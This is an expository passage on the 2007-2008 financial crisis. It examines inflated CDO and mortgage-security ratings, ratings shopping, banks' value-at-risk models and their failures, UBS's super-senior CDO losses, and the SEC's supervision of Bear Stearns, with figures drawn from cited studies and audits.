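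In 84% of cases the agency made the AAA tranche larger than its model implied, on average by 12.1 percentage points of the whole deal. The increase was largest for the riskiest deals. In the fifth of CDOs with the smallest model-implied AAA tranches, the AAA share was 42.6% of the deal under the model and 69.4% in the agency's actual rating. In the fifth with the largest model-implied AAA tranches, the adjustment was close to zero.

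Griffin and Tang tested several good reasons an analyst might have for overruling the model, including the experience of the CDO's manager, insurance on the deal and extra collateral. None of them explained the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later. If the analysts had been using sound information that the model lacked, those CDOs should have done no worse than others.

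The same data show that the agency departed from its published standards. Of the AAA CDO tranches that closed before April 2007, only 1.4% met the agency's limit on the probability of default for a AAA rating, and more than nine in ten met only the looser limit for AA. New deals began to comply exactly around April 1, 2007, but follow-up reports on older deals kept using the looser limit. This pattern is hard to explain as a mistake about house prices.

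Without the adjustments and the looser limit, the AAA tranches would have averaged a BBB rating. Griffin and Tang estimate that investors would then have paid about $86 billion less for the 916 CDOs.

Even so, the study is better evidence about the agency's conduct than about the cause of the losses. Suppose a $100 million CDO recovers only $20 million from its assets. If the AAA tranche is $75 million, it loses 73%. If the agency had followed its model, the AAA tranche would have been 12 points smaller, at $63 million, and would still have lost 68%. The model was badly wrong about the worst CDOs, and allowing larger AAA tranches than it supported made only a modest difference.

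Griffin and Tang also had no direct evidence of motive. S&P's president told Congress in October 2008 that the SEC had examined the company and found no evidence that it had compromised its standards to please issuers. The SEC had reviewed more than two million of the agencies' emails and found a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous, an analyst complained that the model did not capture half of a deal's risk, but added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

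The best evidence on rating standards for ordinary mortgage securities comes from *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010). It compares the share of each deal that got a high rating with the risk of the deal's loans, for subprime and Alt-A (between subprime and prime) deals issued between 2001 and 2007. Riskier deals did get smaller highly rated shares, so the ratings contained useful information. But standards fell progressively from the start of 2005 to the middle of 2007, as equally risky deals got larger highly rated shares.

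Moody's chief executive told the Senate subcommittee that the company had steadily raised its loss estimates for subprime pools between 2003 and 2006 and had demanded more protection for each rating (*Testimony of Raymond W. McDaniel*). Its standards could still have fallen if the loans were getting riskier faster than the requirements were rising. For example, if an agency raises the required cushion from 20% to 23% while the loans become twice as risky, the same rating provides less protection relative to the risk.

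The timing fits a conflict of interest, because 2005 to 2007 was when the agencies had the most business to win or lose. It also fits a simpler explanation, that analysts, like nearly everyone else, grew more confident as house prices rose. Ashcraft and colleagues also found that, over the whole period, deals with a high share of low-documentation loans, where the borrower had not fully proved an income, did worse than other deals with the same ratings. General optimism explains this less easily. An agency could have seen from the arranger's file that it knew less about these borrowers, and it failed to allow for that.

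The Senate report *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* documents that analysts at Moody's and S&P knew about lax lending, mortgage fraud and unsustainable house prices. Both companies had begun to publish warnings as early as 2003, but they went on issuing inflated ratings until July 2007. In a reply to the report, quoted in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, S&P regretted that "like many others" it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn. That may be true, but its own warnings show that it had foreseen some trouble.

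Evidence also suggests that many people on Wall Street believed in the ratings. Cordell and colleagues compared CDO dealers after allowing for differences between their deals. The four whose CDOs did worst, Morgan Stanley, Citigroup, Bear Stearns and UBS, had all lost heavily on such securities themselves, often on the top tranches of CDOs they had created. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank, which were betting against the mortgage market, sold CDOs that did about as well as those of small dealers. Banks that knew the top tranches were bad are unlikely to have kept so many, although a trader with a large annual bonus might not have cared.

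On balance, the errors in the agencies' models were large enough to explain most of the CDO losses without favoritism. The agencies' wish to keep clients probably contributed to the looser standards and the adjustments beyond the model, since both consistently favored clients. No study has been able to separate the effect of this motive from that of optimism.

### Why a second or third rating added little

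Most deals had more than one rating. Of the 1,840 AAA tranches in the study by Cordell and colleagues, 1,306 had ratings from Moody's and S&P, and another 364 had ratings from Fitch as well. The tranches with three ratings did not do significantly better than those with two.

One possible reason is ratings shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for an opinion and uses only the favorable ones. Griffin and Tang explain that this was easy because the agencies gave CDO arrangers free access to their rating software, so an arranger could adjust a deal until it just qualified for the ratings it needed. If the arranger and an agency could not agree, the arranger could pay a small fee to break the contract and go to another agency. The sale usually depended on getting the promised ratings, so the arranger had a strong incentive to shop for them.

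Ratings shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency gives its honest estimate. Suppose three agencies think that 70%, 74% and 78% of a deal should be rated AAA. Their average is 74%, but an issuer that needs only one rating will choose the agency that said 78%. Over many deals, the published ratings will be too high.

Requiring two ratings would help in this example. The issuer would drop the strictest agency, but the AAA tranche would have to satisfy the other two and could make up at most 74% of the deal. The 2001 rule required a second rating only for tranches that a bank did not expect to trade.

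This remedy works only if the agencies make different mistakes. If all three assume too little correlation and the correct AAA share is 40%, a second rating lowers the share from 78% to 74%, and a third lowers it to 70%. The remaining error of 30 percentage points comes from the shared assumption and is much larger than the differences between the agencies.

The record of AAA CDO tranches points more to shared assumptions than to ratings shopping. If issuers had often left out the third agency because it was more pessimistic, tranches with only two ratings should have done worse than those with three, but there was no clear difference. Cordell and colleagues took this as a sign that the agencies' models were much alike. Competition may instead have already made the strictest agency relax its standards, so that leaving it out no longer mattered. In either case, the third rating gave investors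 little new information.

The agencies had several things in common besides their models. They relied on data from the same arrangers, so a borrower's false income could end up in every agency's data. They published their methods in enough detail for an arranger to predict the cushion each would demand. None had data on how subprime securities behaved when house prices fell across the country.

Investors could have checked the ratings independently, and some did not rely on them alone. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, He, Qian and Strahan (2011) compared mortgage securities from large and small issuers, on the theory that an agency has more reason to please a big client. HousingWire reported that in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, the extra interest on large issuers' tranches was about 10% higher than on small issuers' tranches with similar ratings. If a small issuer paid 0.50 percentage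 points over the benchmark rate, a large one would pay 0.55. Buyers seem to have suspected that large issuers' ratings were slightly too generous, but the difference was tiny compared with the losses on CDOs.

Investors generally trusted the ratings too much. *Credit Ratings and Security Prices in the Subprime MBS Market* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2011) found that the prices of subprime securities followed their ratings closely, even after accounting for many facts about the loans. The part of a rating that those facts did not explain was much worse at predicting defaults than prices. In 2001 bank regulators had counted on investors to keep the raters honest, but prices that mostly followed the ratings could not provide that check.

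Cordell and colleagues point out that the data company Intex and other vendors sold loan-level information on most of these mortgage pools, and that an investor could trace nearly every CDO back to its loans. Lack of data was therefore not the main obstacle to checking the ratings independently. Data quality worsened as lending standards fell, but a buyer, or a supervisor with access to the same vendors, could still have calculated how small a rise in mortgage losses would wipe out a mezzanine CDO.

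## Did the banks' models catch what the ratings missed?

Large banks held many of their mortgage securities for trading, where their own value-at-risk (VaR) models helped determine how much capital they had to hold. These models rarely caught the error when a rating was too generous. They reacted slowly when market conditions worsened, and some banks had built the ratings into their models for the securities that caused the largest losses.

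### Five banks before and after June 2007

In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (2014), Federal Reserve economists O'Brien and Szerszen checked the models of five large American banks, which they did not name, against the banks' daily trading results. The banks had given these figures to the Fed, in most cases starting in the early 2000s. The paper dates the crisis from June 2007.

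With an accurate 1% VaR, the exceedance rate would be 1%.

| Bank | Exceedance rate before June 2007 | Exceedance rate from June 2007 | Crisis rate as a number per 250 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8 or 9 |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 13 |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% | 7 |

Before the crisis the VaR figures were too high. At the four banks with enough data, the average VaR was between 1.8 and 3.5 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days. During the crisis the figures were much too low. At banks 2 and 4, the average VaR was less than a third of that loss.

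The banks' models had looked cautious earlier partly because of an accounting mismatch. VaR covered only changes in the value of the banks' positions, but the trading results it was compared with also included fees, commissions and interest. A bank with a VaR of $10 million that lost $12 million on its positions and earned $3 million in fees would report a loss of $9 million, so the day would not count as an exceedance.

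The exceedance rates also don't measure how large the losses were. On bank 2's worst day, its loss exceeded its VaR by about 38 times its average VaR. Even with the highest multiplier, the VaR charge was about 12.6 times the one-day VaR, so bank 2 lost roughly three times that charge in a single day.

During the crisis, the models kept some predictive value at banks 1, 3 and 5, where VaR still tended to be higher before days with large gains or losses. At banks 2 and 4, VaR no longer had any significant relation to the next day's result.

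### Why good years gave no warning

Over the whole period, the exceedance rates at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run average would have concluded that most of the models worked. But a bank with no exceedances in 1,200 calm days and a 4% rate over 400 days of crisis would still average exactly 1%, with 16 exceedances in 1,600 days.

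The average does not show that the losses were clustered. A bank can absorb a loss above its VaR every few months because it earns money in between. If the same number of losses come within a year and a half, they can use up its capital at a time when other banks are also losing money and few investors will supply more. O'Brien and Szerszen tested whether the exceedances were independent of one another, and clearly rejected independence for every bank over the whole period.

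A backtest in 2005 could show only that the bank's losses that year had been small compared with its VaR. House prices were rising, so a model would have passed whether or not it allowed for a national fall in prices.

The records were suspiciously clean. An accurate 1% model has only about an 8% chance of going 250 days without an exceedance (0.99 to the 250th power), yet some of these banks went years without one. Supervisors had little reason to object, since a VaR that is too high makes a bank hold more capital. But the clean records were a sign that the models did not describe the banks' results very well, even in good times.

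The Fed had evidence of this pattern years earlier. In *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2001), Berkowitz and O'Brien, who was already at the Federal Reserve Board, studied six large American banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Only one bank had more than three exceedances, though about five would be expected in 500 days. Almost all the exceedances came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed.

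At two banks, the losses that exceeded the models' VaR estimates did so by an average of more than two standard deviations. If trading results followed a normal distribution, losses that large would almost never happen.

In 2002, six years before the mortgage crisis, a Journal of Finance paper co-written by an economist at one of the main bank supervisors showed that banks' VaR was too high in calm markets and too low in a panic. But the losses of 1998 did not bring down any of the six banks, and a reader could reasonably have taken the generally high VaR figures as good news.

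### Slow models that moved together

Three of the five banks in the later study used historical simulation. In this method, a bank calculates what its current positions would have gained or lost on each day of a past period. It then ranks the results and finds the loss that only 1% of them exceed.

With three years of data, or about 750 trading days, the VaR is roughly the eighth-worst result. Suppose that result is a loss of $20 million, and then the market turns and one day's moves would have cost the bank $100 million. That day goes to the top of the list, and the old seventh-worst result, perhaps a loss of $21 million, becomes the eighth-worst. The VaR does not reach $100 million until there have been eight such days. Banks also added new market data about a month late on average.

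A model can react faster. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' figures with a standard statistical model, known as GARCH, that used only each bank's past trading results. In its simplest form:

next day's variance = *a* + *b* × today's variance + *c* × (today's surprise)²

Variance is the square of volatility, the surprise is the difference between the day's result and the expected one, and *a*, *b* and *c* are estimated from past data. One large loss raises the forecast immediately.

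During the crisis this model had exceedance rates of 2.4% to 3.4%. It did much better than the banks' own models for banks 2 and 4, slightly better for banks 1 and 3, and slightly worse for bank 5. It missed bank 2's worst day by about as much as the bank's model had, and it overreacted after very large losses. A better formula would have corrected some of the slowness, but a model based on past losses cannot predict the first large loss.

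The banks' slowness also made their VaR figures move together. Correlations between different banks' VaR ranged from −0.11 to 0.71 before the crisis and from 0.58 to 0.82 during it. Correlations between their daily trading results were much lower, from −0.02 to 0.45.

Economists had worried that VaR would make a panic worse. If a fall in prices raised every bank's VaR at once, all the banks would have to sell, and prices would fall further. O'Brien and Szerszen found that the VaR figures rose together because all of them were catching up over months. They doubted that such gradual changes could cause the strong effect the theory predicts.

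The banks had separate models, but their VaR moved together, which is a form of shared error. A supervisor who compared several banks in early 2008 would have seen VaR rising gently at all of them and might have been reassured. Banks' VaR does not have to move together, since Berkowitz and O'Brien had found no common pattern in it in 1998, even during the worst three months.

### Were banks hiding risk on purpose?

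A bank that underreports its VaR can hold less capital immediately, while any increase in its multiplier comes later, perhaps when capital is easier to raise. Banks already short of capital should be the most tempted to underreport.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) tested this idea on 16 commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe. An accurate model should produce about 0.63 exceedances per quarter. The banks averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013.

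The paper then compared each bank with itself over time, allowing for what was happening to all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter, about twice the overall average of 0.54. This suggests that weak banks understated their risk. A weak bank may well take more risk, but if it reported that risk honestly, its VaR would rise and the number of exceedances would stay the same.

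An innocent explanation is also possible. The banks least prepared for the crisis may have had both the largest capital losses and the worst models. Begley and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because banks update their models often and should not be surprised quarter after quarter. But the Fed study found that banks' VaR took months to catch up, so we would expect repeated surprises even at banks that used their models honestly.

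Begley and colleagues' better test uses the line between the green and yellow zones of the backtesting table. A bank with four exceedances in the past year had a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but a bank with five already faced closer supervision and had less to lose from another. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just below it. Model quality is unlikely to differ that much between banks with four exceedances and banks with five. Still, most banks had no exceedances in most quarters, so relatively few cases can have been close to the line.

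Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found similar behavior outside the trading book. When several banks share a loan, each reports its own estimate of the risk, and banks with less capital reported lower estimates. This comparison is cleaner because the banks are assessing the same loans.

Some banks probably underreported their risk deliberately, but the gain was limited, because the VaR-based charge averaged 4.1% of core capital in 2008 for the banks in Begley and colleagues' sample. Deliberate underreporting also does not explain the largest losses well, because banks that knew how risky their super-senior tranches were could have sold them, which would have been better for the banks than hiding the risk from supervisors.

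### How a rating got into a VaR figure

Super-senior CDO tranches were too new and too rarely traded to have the price history that a VaR model needs. The Senior Supervisors Group, which brought together seven supervisors from five countries, including the Fed, the OCC and the SEC, questioned eleven large banks and securities firms for its *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). It found that some of the firms that later lost the most had used the price history of AAA corporate bonds as a stand-in for that of the CDO tranches. These firms assumed that the prices of the two would be equally steady because they had the same rating.

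This was a bad assumption because a top-rated company usually gets into trouble for reasons of its own, while a CDO tranche loses value when many borrowers default together. The tranche also becomes much more sensitive to losses as they use up the layers below it, so a steady price before that point can't be used to predict what happens afterwards.

The rating also affected how banks valued the tranches on their own books. Firms that trusted the AAA rating kept valuing super-senior tranches at or near face value even after the underlying mortgages had begun to go bad. This undermined the backtest, because a bank that does not change a tranche's price reports no loss on it. The model passes because the same mistake affects both the VaR and the reported result.

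When such a bank changed its valuation, months of losses could appear in a single day. The Senior Supervisors Group gave this as one cause of the exceedances in late 2007, although firms attributed most of them to markets being more volatile than in the past. The firms reported between two and sixteen exceedances in the third quarter of 2007.

A model that takes its volatility and price from the rating will usually be wrong when the rating is wrong, so using both gives little more protection than using one. The same problem arises when several supervisors rely on one measure.

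Some firms tested their valuations against actual trades and used those prices in their VaR models. Their VaR responded sooner than VaR that depended on ratings. The capital rules allowed either approach.

### UBS and the positions that disappeared

The Swiss bank UBS lost more on American mortgage securities than most of its competitors. Its main supervisor was the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, but UBS, like American banks, followed international practice and used a VaR model to calculate the capital for its trading positions. *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the public summary of the Commission's investigation, describes how the bank's controls failed.

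UBS created CDOs and sold tranches of them to investors. The super-senior tranches paid so little interest that they were hard to sell, so UBS kept them. Its own AA+ rating let it borrow cheaply enough to profit from a tiny margin on a large holding. At a hypothetical margin of 0.1 percentage points, $50 billion of super-senior tranches would earn $50 million a year.

UBS held about $50 billion of these tranches when the crisis began, and had been adding to them in the first half of 2007. It wrote them down by about $21.7 billion. They were the largest source of loss in its total write-downs of $42.8 billion for 2007 and the first half of 2008.

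UBS's managers believed that they had hedged much of this risk. For some tranches, the bank had bought protection from specialist bond insurers, but it overlooked that these insurers were more likely to fail if the CDOs went bad. For others, it had bought protection against only the first 2% to 4% of losses. In both cases, UBS treated the tranche as hedged and left it out of the totals that went to senior managers. For example, a $10 billion holding with 4% protection would have been reported to them as zero exposure, but if it lost 40% of its value, the bank would lose $4 billion and recover $400 million.

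UBS staff regarded the bank's super-senior positions as "VaR neutral", meaning that they added nothing to its value at risk (VaR). The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that UBS had given too much weight to the AAA rating and that this had carried over into its risk measures. Because the positions appeared to add no VaR, key internal risk reports did not include them. They also needed very little capital.

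As a rough calculation, suppose UBS had left out the hedges and applied a daily volatility of 0.05%, the invented figure for calm-year mortgage bonds, to the whole $50 billion. The one-day VaR would have been about $58 million and the capital charge, with a multiplier of three, about $550 million. The write-down on the tranches was almost 40 times that charge.

The error passed through five stages.

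| Stage | What it relied on | Result for a super-senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| Loan data | the arranger, usually without checks | borrowers looked better than they were |
| Rating | the loan data and the agencies' earlier ratings of mortgage tranches | AAA |
| Bank's model | the AAA rating and the hedges | little or no VaR |
| Capital figure | the model | a small requirement |
| Supervisor | the capital figure and the bank's own risk reports | a bank that seemed safe |

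At each stage somebody could have examined the loans themselves. UBS would have found this difficult because its risk systems held too little information about them, including the year they were made. The Swiss commission described a "chain reaction" in which nobody caught the initial errors at later stages and every risk measure, including the stress tests, relied on overly optimistic assumptions. The stress tests were supposed to cover events that VaR left out, but UBS had rejected harsher scenarios as unrealistic.

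A limit on the face value of the tranches would have worked even if the rating was wrong. Most of UBS's businesses had no such limit. The bank had discussed firm limits on the growth of its balance sheet since 2005 but introduced them only in mid-2007.

UBS also had warnings from its own staff. At a meeting about earlier losses, its internal auditors mentioned that an AAA rating on a CDO was different from one on other debt. The risk committee asked for a detailed review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had started. UBS's mortgage analysts gave investors a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". But they did not expect AAA securities to suffer, so even a manager who read everything they wrote might have kept the super-senior tranches.

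### What the Swiss commission would not conclude

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission said no single factor could explain the write-downs. It also blamed an ambitious plan to catch up with competitors, cheap internal funding that took no account of risk, and the distraction of closing Dillon Read Capital Management, a UBS unit that invested for wealthy clients. It accepted that bad luck played some role.

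That unit accounted for about 22% of the write-downs, or some $9.4 billion, but held no significant super-senior positions of the kind that hurt the investment bank, so its losses need another explanation. Cheap funding helps explain why the super-senior holding was so profitable to build, while the rating and the VaR model mainly explain why nobody stopped it from growing.

The Swiss commission concluded that UBS had broken the legal requirement of proper business conduct, but it found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bigger bonuses, or that risk controllers had seen the danger and ignored it.

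These findings deserve some caution. The Swiss commission's investigation started from UBS's own inquiry and confirmed its conclusions in all relevant respects. The commission had also supervised UBS, and it admitted that supervisors had failed to recognize the danger in time. Both UBS and the commission had an interest in describing the crisis as unforeseeable. The commission did say that no one could have foreseen the crisis's practical effects and speed, but it also reported that some of UBS's competitors had begun to reduce their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006.

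Backtesting did eventually show that UBS's model was failing, but a backtest can count a loss only after the bank has suffered it. Begley and colleagues report that UBS had 25 exceedances in one quarter, when an accurate model would normally have had none or one.

### The firms that doubted the ratings

In November 2007 the Senior Supervisors Group met the senior managers of its eleven firms to find out why some had done so much better than others. The firms that did better had been skeptical of the ratings on complex securities. Before the crisis they had built up their own staff to study the underlying loans and had valued their holdings themselves. The few firms that had models to value super-senior mortgage tranches before the third quarter of 2007 could consider selling or hedging early, and they generally avoided large unexpected write-downs.

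These firms also looked for evidence that their valuations were wrong. Some told traders to sell a small part of a holding to see what price it would fetch. Others paid attention when a trading partner disputed the value of a security it had received as collateral, since the partner might know something they didn't. Many of the firms that lost more had good systems for judging credit risk in their other businesses but relied on the rating agencies for CDOs.

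The better firms used several risk measures, sometimes including the face value of their positions, and managers argued about the results. They did not have a superior version of VaR. At some of them, concerns reached senior managers by the summer of 2006, which gave them up to a year to act while hedges were still affordable. Most of the eleven firms said their VaR had performed as expected, although many also found weaknesses in its assumptions. When firms recalculated VaR with newer data, most of the figures rose by 30% to 80%.

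In the letter accompanying its findings, the Senior Supervisors Group wrote only that certain practices "may be associated" with good or bad results. It pointed out that it had studied eleven firms and that its findings were supervisors' judgments. It also noted that the turmoil was not over, and a firm that looked well run in December 2007 could still have failed in September 2008.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they asked about risk management, so they may have judged the more successful firms too favorably. Managers may also have remembered their doubts as stronger than they were. And the doubts may not have caused the better results. A firm that had decided to stay out of CDOs for some other reason could doubt the ratings without giving up fees, while a firm that earned large fees from CDOs had a strong incentive to believe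 them.

The comparison therefore doesn't prove that UBS would have avoided its losses if it had hired a team to value its own CDOs. Its managers might have ignored the team, as they failed to act on the auditors' remark. The comparison also doesn't establish how much smaller total losses would have been if every firm had been skeptical. If they had all tried to sell in 2006, prices would have fallen sooner, and somebody would still have owned the tranches.

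But a few firms did doubt the ratings, value the securities themselves and act in time, using information available before the crisis. Even these few cases are strong evidence against the claim that nobody could have known.

It also limits how much the capital rules can be blamed. American firms under the same rules could choose to trust the ratings or check them, so the rules did not force any firm to hold tens of billions of dollars of super-senior tranches, though they made it cheap to do so. The rules also did little to help supervisors tell the careful firms from the careless ones, because the eleven firms had generally entered the crisis with much more capital than the rules required.

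## What did the SEC see at Bear Stearns?

Bear Stearns was the smallest of the five investment banks in the SEC's CSE program. It met the program's capital and liquidity standards throughout its membership, including the week it collapsed in March 2008. The SEC also knew a good deal about the firm's mortgage business, because staff from the agency's Division of Trading and Markets met the firm's risk managers every month.

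The SEC Office of Inspector General audited this supervision in 2008 at the request of Senator Charles Grassley. The auditors hired Albert Kyle, a finance professor at the University of Maryland, who read the division's internal memoranda on the firm. Calculated Risk (2008), in *Grassley*, quoted a Bloomberg report that the inspector general had deleted 136 references from the public version of the audit at the division's request, many to SEC memos and meetings.

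### Compliant to the end

A firm in the program had to warn the SEC if its capital fell, or seemed likely to fall, below 10% of its risk-weighted assets. Bear Stearns stayed above 10%, according to its own figures, which the auditors did not recalculate. Just before the collapse, its total assets were about 33 times its equity, so a 3% fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out nearly all of its equity.

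A firm can have assets worth 33 times its capital and still report a capital ratio above 10%. Suppose it has $330 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital, all of it equity. If its models and the credit ratings produce an average risk weight of 30%, its risk-weighted assets are $99 billion and its capital ratio is 10.1%. At an average risk weight of 60%, the ratio would be only 5.1%, so the firm's compliance depends on whether the risk weights are right.

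The SEC also expected each firm to be able to survive for a year without unsecured loans, which are backed only by the borrower's promise to repay. Under the SEC's 2006 agreements with Britain's Financial Services Authority, Bear Stearns had to hold at least $5 billion in cash and easily sold securities, and the four larger firms had to hold $10 billion each. Bear Stearns held $7.6 billion in May 2007 and $21 billion in early March 2008.

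This test assumed that a firm could always borrow against good collateral. In the week of March 10, lenders refused Bear Stearns even when it offered securities worth more than the loan. Erik Sirri, who ran the division, later told a Senate subcommittee that supervisors "simply did not anticipate" a run on a well-capitalized firm with high-quality assets, ThinkAdvisor (2009) reported. Bear Stearns had been less confident. From November 2006 it tried to arrange secured credit that lenders could not withdraw at once, and it tracked how its cash would hold up over a 60-day crisis.

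The SEC maintained that Bear Stearns ran out of liquidity, not capital. The auditors thought it "entirely possible" that thin capital had made lenders unwilling to lend. Investors had been getting nervous for some time. One of the firm's recent ten-year bonds, issued at 3.62 percentage points over Treasury rates, was trading at 4.60 points over by March 2008. The two explanations are compatible, since lenders have more reason to stop lending to a firm whose equity is only 3% of its assets. But the auditors did not set out to determine what caused the collapse, and they wrote that they had no specific evidence that any of the failings they listed had contributed to it.

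### Did the 2004 rule let leverage soar?

Many people blamed the firms' high leverage on the rule that created the program. The New York Sun reported that Lee Pickard, a former director of the SEC division, believed the 2004 change led to the failure of Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. Mother Jones' *Sparsely Attended*, which drew on a New York Times article, said the SEC had voted to allow more leverage. In the popular version, the rule removed a leverage limit of 12 or 15 to 1, and the firms' leverage rose to 33 to 1.

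This version confuses two ratios. The old limit compared a broker-dealer's debts with its net capital, whereas the figure of 33 to 1 compares the assets of the whole Bear Stearns group with its equity. In its reply to the audit, the division also pointed out that these firms' broker-dealers were exempt from the old limit because they used the alternative test, which required net capital of at least 2% of what customers owed them. A broker-dealer whose customers owed it $20 billion needed $400 million in net capital.

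The timing doesn't fit the popular version either, because firms could already be highly leveraged under the old rule. GAO's *Financial Crisis Highlights Need to Improve Oversight of Leverage at Financial Institutions* (2009) compared the assets and equity of four of the five firms over time. At the end of fiscal 1998, three of the four had assets of at least 28 times their equity, a higher ratio than at the end of fiscal 2006.

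A weaker form of the accusation is more plausible. For broker-dealers that used the alternative test, haircuts on the securities they held limited how much they could borrow. Once models replaced those haircuts, a firm could have held the same securities with less capital. The five firms' total leverage was already high before the change, so it is hard to tell from that figure how far they used this freedom.

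In 2008 the division defended the program's lack of a group-wide leverage limit. It argued that a leverage ratio counts a dollar of Treasury bonds the same as a dollar of emerging-market shares, misses much of the risk in derivatives, and encourages firms to move assets off their balance sheets. These are real weaknesses, but a limit on total assets would still have worked when the risk weights were wrong. SEC staff believed in early 2006 that Bear Stearns was still tidying up its balance sheet at the end of each quarter, which suggests the firm knew that lenders cared about its leverage.

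### What the staff knew

The auditors listed problems that the division had known about, some since before Bear Stearns joined the program in November 2005. The division disputed much of the list.

| What the division knew, according to the auditors | The division's reply |
|---|---|
| The firm's mortgage holdings had grown for years and sometimes exceeded its own limits | It was not the SEC's job to dictate strategy; staff monitored the holdings and discussed breaches with the firm |
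| Reviews of mortgage models were late, and some were unfinished when the firm collapsed | The firm reviewed its mortgage models between September 2006 and December 2007 |
| The risk managers were experts in exotic derivatives rather than mortgages, and key people left | Mortgage model controls continued during the vacancies, and a new head of model validation arrived in September 2007 |
| VaR left out the risk of wider credit spreads on prime and near-prime mortgages without a government-backed guarantee | The firm regularly improved its VaR system and data after joining the program |

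Kyle complained that the firm should have completed the model reviews before subprime losses mounted in February 2007. The division's dates do little to rebut this, because they show that the process ended in December 2007.

The gap in the VaR model was serious because a wider spread lowers a bond's price even if every borrower keeps paying. A common approximation is:

percentage fall in price = duration × rise in the spread

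Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. If bonds have a duration of four and the spread rises by two percentage points, their price falls by about 8%, a loss of about $800 million on a $10 billion holding. A model that leaves out the spread would not show this risk.

Kyle also found that Bear Stearns used VaR, the measure around which the SEC had built its capital rule, more for reporting to regulators than for managing its own risk. Its traders had their own models and may not have used VaR much. Some trading desks were betting on subprime mortgages while others were betting against them.

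Supervision within the SEC was also poorly coordinated. A separate inspections office had found weaknesses at Bear Stearns in 2005. In March 2007 the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, gave the division responsibility for inspecting most of the investment bank groups, including Bear Stearns. The division assumed that the inspections office would follow up the 2005 findings, but the inspections office thought this was no longer its job. The SEC had also approved four of the five firms for the program, including Bear Stearns, before it had finished inspecting them.

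### A meeting in June 2007

SEC staff notes titled *Bear Stearns Packet Dated May 30, Meeting held on June 20* cover the firm's May 2007 results and the trouble at two hedge funds it managed. Both funds had bet heavily on mortgage securities with borrowed money.

One Bear Stearns mortgage desk had lost $110 million that month. Most of the loss came from second mortgages and from subprime residuals, which absorb a pool's first losses. This was the third wave of such write-downs, and the firm expected more. But the mortgage business as a whole had made about $190 million. Another desk had earned $93 million by betting against subprime securities, and a third desk had raised its valuation of some other residuals by $45 million.

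The firm's one-week VaR fell over the month from $63.6 million to $60.3 million, so someone who looked only at the VaR would have thought the firm was becoming a little safer. The firm attributed only about $10 million of its VaR to the desk that had lost $110 million. Comparing those two figures exaggerates how much the VaR understated the desk's risk, because a desk's share of the total is smaller than its VaR would be on its own, and a month is longer than a week.

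The SEC's staff asked whether other hedge funds could get into the same trouble, and learned that Bear Stearns had lent about $1 billion to dozens of funds against CDO tranches and similar securities. They noted that the firm still had no head of model review, and wrote themselves reminders to ask about unstable VaR figures and a growing collection of unsold CDO assets. They skipped a session on bank debt because the agenda was full and the firm's risk manager had another meeting.

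The notes contain no request that Bear Stearns sell mortgage securities or raise capital. They were informal, and the division complained that the auditors had treated such memoranda as final conclusions, so a senior official could have made a request elsewhere. But Kyle searched the division's records and found no sign that the division had formally required or informally pressed the firm to raise equity before March 2008. That month, the division asked whether the firm was considering raising equity. Bear Stearns raised no additional capital in 2007 or 2008.

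The same notes describe how Bear Stearns became the only secured lender to one of the two funds. By June 25 the fund needed to borrow $1.6 billion against collateral worth an estimated $1.7 billion to $2 billion. The collateral could therefore fall by between 6% and 20%, depending on its actual value, before the firm lost money.

Kyle thought the firm should have held at least as much capital against this loan as if it had owned the securities, because the fund's investors would get most of the gain if the securities rose in value, while the firm would bear the loss if they fell far enough. Based on the SEC's records, he thought the firm might have held less. The division answered that the firm had in effect treated the securities as already on its balance sheet, and had held more capital than the Basel rules required. The fund later failed to meet its lender's demands for more collateral,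 and Bear Stearns took over the securities and wrote them down.

### The missing scenario

Firms in the program also ran stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis. In 2005 Bear Stearns showed SEC staff a list of proposed tests, including wider credit spreads on high-grade and high-yield mortgage securities. These tests could have covered the gap in the firm's VaR. Kyle found no evidence that, before 2007, the firm ran them or discussed them with the staff again.

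Even those proposals left out the crisis that mattered most, in which house prices fall and the market for mortgage securities freezes at the same time. A firm can limit its losses by selling if house prices fall while the market still works, and a firm with secure funding can wait out a freeze if borrowers keep paying. When both happen, loans go bad, nobody will buy the securities, and lenders stop accepting them as collateral. The firm has to mark down its holdings, which reduces its capital just when it needs to reassure its lenders.

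The auditors found no record that the division and Bear Stearns had discussed this combination. They found that the staff had examined problems at one of the firm's subsidiaries in the spring of 2006. Kyle believed these problems involved precisely the kinds of risk that became the subprime crisis. The staff did not press the firm to build a stress test from that experience or to reduce its subprime holdings.

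In February 2007 Bear Stearns reported large write-downs on its residuals, which the division described as a meltdown. By July the losses had reached AAA securities backed by near-prime loans, and the firm lost $570 million on mortgages that month. Toward the end of 2007 it developed a stress test for a housing-led recession. By then it could no longer easily sell its mortgage securities, so the test could only help it choose hedges.

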